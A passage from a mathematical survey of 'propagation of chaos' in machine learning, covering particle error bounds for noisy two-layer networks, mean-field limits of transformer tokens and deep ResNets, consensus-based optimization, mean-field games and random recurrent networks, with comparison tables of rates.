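Nitanda showed in 2024 that, for the stationary law of N neurons, the gap in the example is at most 1/(2N), whatever λ and α are. In general, the 1 in the numerator is replaced by the mean squared output of a neuron under μ* times a bound on the second derivative of the loss.

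A comparison with independent neurons shows why. The stationary law minimizes G, so its gap is at most the gap of N independent draws from μ*. For independent draws, the entropy term in G is zero. The remaining term is half the mean squared difference between the output of N sampled neurons and that of the limit, which is a variance divided by N. This argument doesn't use the log-Sobolev inequality. If the loss were linear in the network's output, the squared-difference term would also be zero, because the neurons wouldn't interact.

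The table compares the two bounds for N = 1,000, with B = 1, κ = λ/2 and the unnamed constants set to one. The last column gives the theoretical upper bound on the time the limit needs to reduce its gap by a factor of e.

| λ | Guaranteed α | Particle error λ/(αN) | Particle error 1/(2N) | Time 1/(2αλ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.0027 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.030 | 0.0005 | 370 |
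| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 2.2 | 0.0005 | 110,000 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 24,000 | 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁹ |

The entropy bound improves as well. For λ = 0.05, the entropy of all the neurons together is at most 1/(2λ) = 10. With 1,000 neurons, the distribution of a single neuron therefore has entropy at most 0.01 and is within total variation distance about 0.07 of μ*.

This result concerns the end of training. To bound how fast the N neurons get there, Nitanda needs a log-Sobolev inequality for their joint law, and the known constants for that law are much worse than those for a single neuron. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids the joint-law inequality by applying a log-Sobolev inequality to the exact law of one neuron given the others, instead of to the proximal Gibbs law that approximates it. This replaces δ/N with 1/(2N) in the bound that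 holds at all times, and the decay rate depends only on the one-neuron constant.

The gain in the rate can be large. If λ = 0.05, κ = 1 and the loss part of the potential has slope at most one, the one-neuron constant is at least $40e^{-23}$. An earlier estimate for the joint law is of order $e^{-421}$ when its unspecified constants are set to one.

### Merging several networks

Nitanda and colleagues use their bound to justify training several networks in parallel and merging them. Merging M networks of N neurons gives one network of MN neurons whose output is the average of the M outputs. Neurons from different networks are exactly independent, while neurons within a network are only nearly independent.

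In the example, the bound on the gap limits the root-mean-square output error to 1/√N once training has converged. Merging, like any averaging of independent networks, reduces the random part of this error but not the bias.

In experiments, merging reduced the error on synthetic data. Merging LoRA parameters, which are small trainable matrices added to a pretrained language model, also improved predictions. No theorem here covers the LoRA experiment, because that model is not a two-layer network in the mean-field scaling.

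### The price in running time

The exponential no longer appears in the width, but it remains in the rate of convergence, as the last column of the table shows. Glasgow and colleagues make this criticism of the noisy theory in general. For the parity problems that Nitanda and colleagues discuss, for example, earlier bounds required a number of neurons exponential in the input dimension. The new bound removes that requirement, but the guaranteed running time still contains 1/α.

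Some of this slowness is real. If the loss is linear in μ, the neurons don't interact, and each one diffuses in a fixed potential. A neuron then takes time of order $e^{b/\lambda}$ to leave a well of depth b.

A large λ avoids the problem, but then μ* is not a good network. Concentrating the neurons within distance δ of a few good weight vectors raises the entropy term by about λd log(1/δ). For d = 10 and δ = 0.1 this is 23λ, which is smaller than 0.01 only if λ is below about 0.0004, and $e^{1/\lambda}$ is then at least about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual remedy is annealing, which starts with strong noise and reduces it during training. This helps in the early stages but not in the last ones, where the noise is weak. Halving λ squares the factor $e^{B/\lambda}$, so after time t the guarantee allows λ to be no smaller than about B/log t. Glasgow and Bruna study training without noise because, they write,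 learning features with shallow networks typically requires annealing and hence exponential running time.

Other algorithms for the same objective also slow down when the constant α is small. Some alternate between freezing μ and sampling from its proximal Gibbs law. According to Suzuki and colleagues, the sampling step takes a number of gradient evaluations that grows like a power of 1/α, for instance $\alpha^{-5/2}$ with one standard sampler.

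With strong weight decay, the guaranteed time stays bounded however small λ is. Suppose, in the example, that the activation's first two derivatives are at most 1 and that the inputs have the identity as their covariance matrix. The loss then contributes a curvature of at least −1 to the potential in every direction, and the weight decay contributes 2κ. If 2κ > 1, every $V_\mu$ is strongly convex, α is at least (2κ − 1)/λ, and the guaranteed time 1/(2αλ) is at most 1/(2(2κ − 1)). This is also the displacement convex regime, where Arnese and Lacker's sharp uniform bound applies to smooth activations and bounded inputs if the interaction is weak enough. Here, their condition on the interaction becomes 2κ > 1 + √3, or about 2.7. But the loss pushes a neuron with a force of at most 1, so apart from the noise no weight vector can then stay further than 0.37 from the origin, and such a network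 can represent little. Arnese and Lacker leave open whether the sharp rate holds in the flat-convex regime, which is the one that matters for networks.

There is also reason to think the guaranteed times are too pessimistic, because the constant α has to work for every law μ, including those with a high loss. The loss part of the potential contains the factor $f_\mu(x)-y$, so its oscillation is at most the network's root mean square error. While the mean squared error stays below 0.01, the oscillation is at most 0.1, and for λ = 0.05 the Holley–Stroock factor is e⁻² instead of e⁻²⁰.

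Chen, Ren and Wang saw a large discrepancy of this kind in their experiments. They trained networks of 64 to 1,024 neurons, with added noise, to fit 1,000 points of the function sin 2πz₁ + cos 2πz₂, ten times for each width. The loss first fell exponentially, at about the same rate for every width, and then slowed down or levelled off. They truncated the output weights at 100, which makes the Holley–Stroock factor smaller than $e^{-20{,}000}$. They conclude that the bound fails to predict the actual rate.

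## Where else does machine learning use the term, and what does it mean there?

In two-layer networks, the neurons are the particles and training plays the role of time. Other machine learning papers apply the term "propagation of chaos" to words in a text, search points, players in a game and quantum circuits, and sometimes network depth plays the role of time. Several also prove something other than Kac's statement about small groups of particles.

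### Tokens in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, turns each word or word fragment of its input into a vector, called a token. Each layer then adds a small correction to every token. If we treat depth as a continuous variable s between 0 and 1, the attention mechanism moves token i with velocity

$$\frac{dx_i}{ds}=\frac{\sum_j e^{\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle}\,Vx_j}{\sum_j e^{\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle}},$$

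where the matrices Q, K and V are parameters of the layer. The velocity is a weighted average of the vectors $Vx_j$, and the tokens that match token i best get the most weight. The N tokens are the particles and depth plays the part of time. The parameters stay fixed, so this picture involves no training.

*Propagation of Chaos in Contextual Flow Maps* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with the same parameters. One reads N independent draws from a population of tokens, and the other reads the whole population. The paper follows one token, such as the last one, from which a language model predicts the next word. With probability at least 1 − δ, that token's positions in the two models differ by at most $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$ at every depth. The paper proves a weaker bound for the empirical measure of the context tokens, $CN^{-1/d}$ in $W_1$ distance, when the token dimension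 d is at least 3. With 10,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, 1/√N is 0.01 and $N^{-1/d}$ is 0.99.

The single token does better for the same reason as in the coupling argument. The numerator and denominator of the velocity are each an average of a fixed function over the tokens, so each has a sampling error of order 1/√N in any dimension. For example, if Q = 0 and V is the identity, all tokens get equal weight and each moves at a velocity equal to the average token. If the population has mean zero and total variance one, the average of N tokens starts about 1/√N from zero and grows like $e^s$. By s = 1, every token is off by about 1.72/√N, or 0.017 for 10,000 tokens.

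The exponential factor from Grönwall's inequality weakens the bound less here than in long training runs, because s never exceeds 1. The constant C depends on how large the tokens and parameters can be, but not on the dimension or the number of parameters.

*A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (Liu and Herty, 2026) bounds the largest gap between any token and its partner in a synchronous coupling. The proof controls the velocity error using the $W_2$ distance between the empirical measure and its limit, so the rate is $N^{-1/4}$ below four dimensions and $N^{-1/d}$ above.

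Both papers treat the input tokens as independent draws and ignore their order, although the words of a text are neither independent nor interchangeable. In *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026), the interaction depends on the tokens' positions in the sequence, so the limit has a separate law for each relative position i/N. Sznitman's equivalence doesn't apply directly because the tokens are no longer exchangeable. The paper obtains the limit by compactness and derives the error estimates from a bound on the covariances between tokens.

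### Very deep transformers

The fixed depth matters because depth plays the role of time in these models. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) proves a mean-field limit over finite times, but also gives a counterexample showing that its system "does not obey uniform in time propagation of chaos".

A model that Banerjee studies makes it easy to see how this can happen. The tokens are angles on a circle, and

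$$d\theta^i_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N g(\theta^j_t-\theta^i_t)\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau}\,dB^i_t,\qquad g(u)=e^{\alpha\cos u}\sin u ,$$

where τ sets the strength of the noise. Each token turns towards the others and pays more attention to nearby ones when α is large. If the tokens start out uniformly spread, the limit never changes, by symmetry. But the uniform law can be unstable. Linearizing the limit equation for α = 1 shows that a small excess of tokens on one side of the circle grows at the rate 0.565 − τ. Without noise, a random excess of size 1/√N therefore becomes a visible cluster after a time of about (log N)/1.13, which is 6 for 1,000 tokens and 12 for a million. More tokens delay the failure only slightly.

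The excess dies out when the noise is stronger than τ = 0.565. With weaker noise, Banerjee's result that the approximation holds for exponentially long times also applies to this model, if one checks separately that the free energy has finitely many critical points up to rotation.

### Training with a shorter context

Chen and colleagues also prove what they call backward propagation of chaos. The theorem bounds the gap between the parameters of two models that start out identical and train by gradient descent, one on N-token samples of each text's population and the other on the full populations. Each model's parameters are one shared set of matrices along the depth, so there is no group of k particles whose independence one could study.

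For some constant C, the loss gradient changes by at most C times the change in the parameters plus C times the change in the context, in $W_1$ distance. If each sampled context is at most ε away from its population, a simplified form of their argument bounds the parameter gap after j steps of size h by

$$\varepsilon\,(e^{Chj}-1).$$

For C = 1, this bound is 1.72ε after 1/h steps and about 22,000ε after 10/h steps. Without a weight penalty, the theorem therefore covers only on the order of 1/h steps. A penalty of strength λ > C brings the two models together faster than the loss can separate them, so the gap never exceeds $C\varepsilon/(\lambda-C)$. For attention, the final bound on the gap is of order √(d/N). As with noisy two-layer networks, a penalty this strong also limits what the model can learn.

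### Units in a deep residual network

Transformers have several attention heads per layer, each with its own Q, K and V. Liu and Herty let the number of heads H grow as well, and find an error of order $\sqrt{\log H/H}$. They call this a law of large numbers and not "a genuine propagation-of-chaos statement", because they draw the heads independently and hold them fixed. Heads trained on a common loss influence one another, so their independence needs a proof.

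Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, gives such a proof for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. With L layers of M units each, the signal h changes from layer to layer by

$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+\frac1{LM}\sum_{j=1}^M\phi(h^{\ell-1},z^{j,\ell}).$$

A unit φ with weights z can be a neuron or an attention head. The LM units are the particles, and time is the number of gradient steps. The limit is a differential equation for the signal, whose velocity at each depth is an average over the law of the units there. Chizat pairs each unit with a copy of the limit that starts from the same weights. For a fixed number of steps, the largest gap in weights, signals or backpropagated gradients is at most of order

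$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{LM}},$$

up to a logarithmic factor.

The sampling error depends on the depth L and the number of units per layer M only through their product LM, so the limit holds as the depth grows even if every layer has a single unit. Each unit hardly changes the signal, and the next layer adds another nearly independent contribution. An earlier analysis gave an error of 1/L + 1/√M, which doesn't vanish as L grows with M fixed.

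In an experiment with ten training examples in ten dimensions, the output error after 100 gradient steps closely followed the fitted formula 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), where L is the number of layers and M is the number of units per layer. For 10,000 units in total, the formula gives an error of 0.017 with 10 layers of 1,000 units and 0.0037 with 100 layers of 100.

The 1/L term is the error from replacing continuous depth with L steps, and it is unrelated to independence. It remains even when all units start with the same weights, which removes the sampling error. For blocks made of two-layer networks, Chizat also tracks the dimension d of the signal and finds a sampling error of √(d/(LM)). Practical networks have M roughly proportional to d, so this term is of order 1/√L, or 0.1 for 100 layers if the constant is one.

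Multiplying the corrections by α also multiplies the sampling error by α. Once α is comparable to √(LM), the initial randomness no longer averages out, and the signal at the start of training follows a stochastic equation.

### Quantum circuits as experts

*On a Central Limit Theorem and Sanov's Principle for Quantum Neural Networks* (Melchor Hernandez, 2026) averages the outputs of N quantum circuits. Each circuit has d adjustable angles, and its output is the expected value of a measurement. The particles are the angle vectors, which move by gradient flow on the squared loss. The equations are the same as for a two-layer network, with a circuit in place of each neuron.

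Earlier work had bounded the mean squared $W_2$ distance between the empirical measure and its limit by a constant times $N^{-2/d}$. The new central limit theorem shows that the difference between the two measures, multiplied by √N, converges to a random limit, and the same holds for the output. Melchor Hernandez presents 1/√N as a faster rate, but it doesn't improve on the old one, because the old bound concerns the whole empirical measure and the new theorem concerns averages of fixed smooth functions.

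### Search points and samples

Consensus-based optimization looks for the minimum of a function f without using its gradient. N search points move according to

$$dX^i_t=-(X^i_t-c_t)\,dt+\sigma\,|X^i_t-c_t|\,dB^i_t,\qquad c_t=\frac{\sum_jX^j_te^{-\alpha f(X^j_t)}}{\sum_je^{-\alpha f(X^j_t)}} .$$

The consensus point $c_t$ is an average that gives more weight to points where f is small, and each point explores more widely the further it is from $c_t$. The search points are the particles, and time is the running time of the algorithm.

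The Lipschitz proof fails here because a few distant points can move $c_t$ a long way. Haug (2026) recounts in *Quantitative Mean-Field Limits for Recent Variants of Consensus-Based Optimization* that a compactness proof first gave the limit without a rate. A coupling proof then gave a mean squared gap of order $1/N$, restricted to runs in which the points stay within a bounded range, and later work removed the restriction. Haug does the same for three variants of the algorithm. If the initial law has only finite fourth moments, the root mean square gap is of order $N^{-1/2}$ on the restricted set of runs and $N^{-1/4}$ without the restriction. For 10,000 points, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1. With six finite moments, the gap without the restriction is also of order $N^{-1/2}$.

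No force holds the cloud of search points in place, only its members to each other. Particles with constant noise and the same lack of confinement have no bound for all time, because their centre wanders forever. Here the noise fades as the points agree. Take σ = 1, a constant f and points on a line that start as independent standard normals. The variance of the cloud then decays like $e^{-t}$, and its centre gains a total variance of only about

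$$\frac1N\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,dt=\frac1N$$

over all time, whereas constant noise adds 2t/N.

*Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for Second-Order Consensus-Based Optimization* (Ha, Hoffmann and Kim, 2026) treats a version with momentum, in which the pull towards $c_t$ and the noise act on the velocities. The mean squared gap in position and velocity between a point and its partner is at most C/N at all times. The proof combines each point's velocity with its distance from the centre and shows that the spread of this combined quantity decays exponentially. The theorem requires a bounded f and restrictions on the parameters. C grows with α, but a large α brings $c_t$ close to the minimum. As with a network's loss, staying close to the limit does not by itself guarantee that the algorithm succeeds.

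Sampling algorithms move points until they represent a target probability law π. Ha and colleagues cite uniform-in-time estimates for one of them, the Ensemble Kalman Sampler. Another, Stein variational gradient descent, uses no noise. Its velocity is the average over the particles y of

$$b(x,y)=k(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)+\nabla_yk(x,y),$$

where the kernel k measures how similar two positions are. This is a pairwise interaction, so when b is Lipschitz, Dobrushin's estimate applies, and the empirical measure follows its limit at the sampling rate for any fixed time.

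Even in the limit N → ∞, the particles may not converge to the target distribution π. Let π be the standard normal law on the line and k(x,y) = 1 + xy. If the particles have mean $m_1$ and mean square $m_2$, the velocity at x is $(1-m_2)x-m_1$. This only shifts and rescales their distribution until it has mean 0 and variance 1. Particles that start uniformly distributed on an interval therefore end uniformly distributed on an interval, for every N and in the limit. Richer kernels avoid this problem, but a bound on the distance to the limit doesn't show whether the limit converges to π.

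### Players in a game

In a mean-field game, each of N players steers its own state, and its costs depend on the distribution of all the players' states. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In mean-field control, one planner steers all the players to minimize their average cost. The particles are the players' states, and time is the time in the game. A player's best action usually depends on the time left and on the whole distribution of states, in a way that is not a sum over pairs of players.

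Arnese and Lacker wrote their theorem for general drifts partly with these problems in mind, and it allows drifts that change with time. They deduce that the relative entropy of k players with respect to k independent players of the limiting game is of order (k/N)². This result concerns marginals in Kac's sense, and its rate is the best possible.

### Neurons with frozen random connections

In a recurrent network, neurons act on one another continuously through connections that differ from pair to pair. Touboul (2026), in *Universality in Randomly Connected Neural Networks*, studies

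$$dX^i_t=\Big(f(X^i_t)+\sum_{j=1}^NJ_{ij}\,S(X^j_t)\Big)dt+\lambda\,dB^i_t ,$$

where S is bounded, and the random connections $J_{ij}$ stay fixed while the network runs. The particles are the neurons' activities and time is physical time. In the 1980s Stuart Geman and Chii-Ruey Hwang conjectured that the limit depends only on a few features of the law of the connections. Touboul formulates three cases.

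If the connections have mean $\bar J/N$ and a variance much smaller than 1/N, their random parts average out and the limit is a McKean–Vlasov equation. For instance, if their standard deviation is $2N^{-3/4}$ and |S| ≤ 1, the random part of a neuron's input has a variance of at most 4/√N, which is 0.04 for 10,000 neurons. Touboul proves convergence for typical fixed connections if their fourth moments are suitably bounded.

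If the variance is σ²/N, the random part no longer vanishes. By the central limit theorem, it becomes a Gaussian input whose covariance over time depends on the network's own activity. Different neurons receive independent inputs, so they can still become independent. For connections with Gaussian-type tails, Touboul proves this on average over the connections, with a logarithmic rate. A rate of 1/log N, for example, would give 0.07 for a million neurons and 0.05 for a billion.

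For connections with heavier tails, there is still only a conjecture. A few large connections should dominate each neuron's input. If the connections are fixed, two neurons should become independent but keep different laws. Only the average over all networks should give the product of identical laws in Kac's definition.

### The other meaning of chaos

The same recurrent networks also show chaos in the everyday sense of sensitivity to small changes. Touboul recalls that Haim Sompolinsky and colleagues found a transition, controlled by the strength of the random connections, from networks in which all activity dies out to networks with chaotic activity. With f(x) = −x, S = tanh, no noise, and connections with mean zero and variance σ²/N, the activity x near rest follows x′ = −x + Jx. The eigenvalues of J fill a disc of radius σ, so small activity dies out for σ < 1 and grows for σ > 1. When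 σ > 1, two copies of a large network that start almost identically drift apart. The equation that Geman and Hwang's conjecture predicts for a single neuron has the same form for σ < 1 and σ > 1, so whether the neurons become independent is a separate question from whether the activity is chaotic.

The "edge of chaos" in deep networks is the analogous boundary before training, with layers in place of time. Let each layer apply tanh and then random weights of variance σ²/N, without offsets. In a wide network, the squared distance between the signals of two nearby inputs changes by a factor

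$$\chi=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\big[\tanh'(\sqrt q\,Z)^2\big]$$

per layer, where Z is standard normal and q is the mean square of the signal before tanh. After 100 layers with χ = 0.9 the squared distance has shrunk to 0.00003 of its initial value, and the network can hardly tell the inputs apart. With χ = 1.1 it would grow about 14,000-fold if the inputs started close enough together. The edge is χ = 1, which here means σ = 1. Backpropagated gradients change by the same factor, so initial weights near the edge make deep networks easier to train.

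Sensitivity involves comparing two inputs to one network, whereas propagation of chaos involves comparing several particles in one run. The two senses are easy to confuse because both calculations use wide networks and are called mean-field theory. The formula for χ also relies on the units of a wide layer being nearly independent.

### How the definition shifts

Touboul uses the classical definition, in which any finite subset of particles becomes independent in the limit. *Mean-field limit from general mixtures of experts to quantum neural networks* (2025) starts from the same idea, that "any finite subset of particles becomes increasingly independent". For its proofs, however, it defines propagation of chaos through coupled trajectories, where each particle stays close to an independent partner.

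Haug likewise gives a definition by coupling, and another in which the Wasserstein distance between the law of all N particles and the product law tends to zero. The coupling definition averages the distance over the particles, which matters because the total doesn't usually vanish. For the Gaussian particles with covariance I + (1/N)J from an earlier example, where J is the all-ones matrix, the total squared $W_2$ distance is 0.17 for every N, so the average per particle is 0.000017 when N = 10,000.

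If the coupling error vanishes for each particle, Kac's property follows, because the total error of any k particles also vanishes. Weak bounds don't imply Kac's property. Glasgow and Bruna describe the weak version as one that "only focuses on the convergence of certain observables". In their case the observable is the network's output, and two networks can have the same output with very different neurons.

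Chen and colleagues stretch the term furthest, using it to mean "quantitative mean-field stability bounds" rather than the convergence of marginals. They say they keep it because it has become standard in machine learning. In this sense, the term covers the gap between two training runs with different context lengths. Glasgow and Bruna similarly extend their theorem from finite width to finite data and finite step size, neither of which concerns independence between neurons.

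### Three questions for a paper that uses the term

- What are the particles, and what makes them dependent? If nothing does, as with attention heads that stay fixed, the result is a law of large numbers.
- What does the theorem bound? It may be the joint law of k particles, the distance to independent partners, the whole empirical measure or one output. For a distance over all N particles, one also needs to know whether it is a sum or an average.
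- What multiplies the power of N? The constant may grow with training time, depth or dimension, and a step-size or depth error may remain however many particles there are.

The table gives the main answers for the theorems above, with N for the number of particles unless the rate names L and M.

| Work | Particles | Time | What the theorem bounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, inference | context tokens | depth | position of one token, for attention | 1/√N |
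| Chen and colleagues, training | none; N is the context length | gradient steps | gap between two sets of parameters, for attention | √(d/N) |
| Liu and Herty | tokens | depth | largest gap to a partner | $N^{-1/4}$ for d < 4, $N^{-1/d}$ for d > 4 |
| Chizat | units in all layers | gradient steps | largest gap to a partner, and the signals | 1/L + 1/√(LM), up to a logarithm |
| Melchor Hernandez | parameters of quantum circuits | gradient flow | fluctuations of averages and of the output | 1/√N |
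| Ha and colleagues | search points | running time, without limit | root mean square gap to a partner | 1/√N |
| Arnese and Lacker | players | time of the game | relative entropy of k players | (k/N)² |
| Touboul, variance σ²/N | neurons | physical time | laws averaged over the connections | logarithmic |
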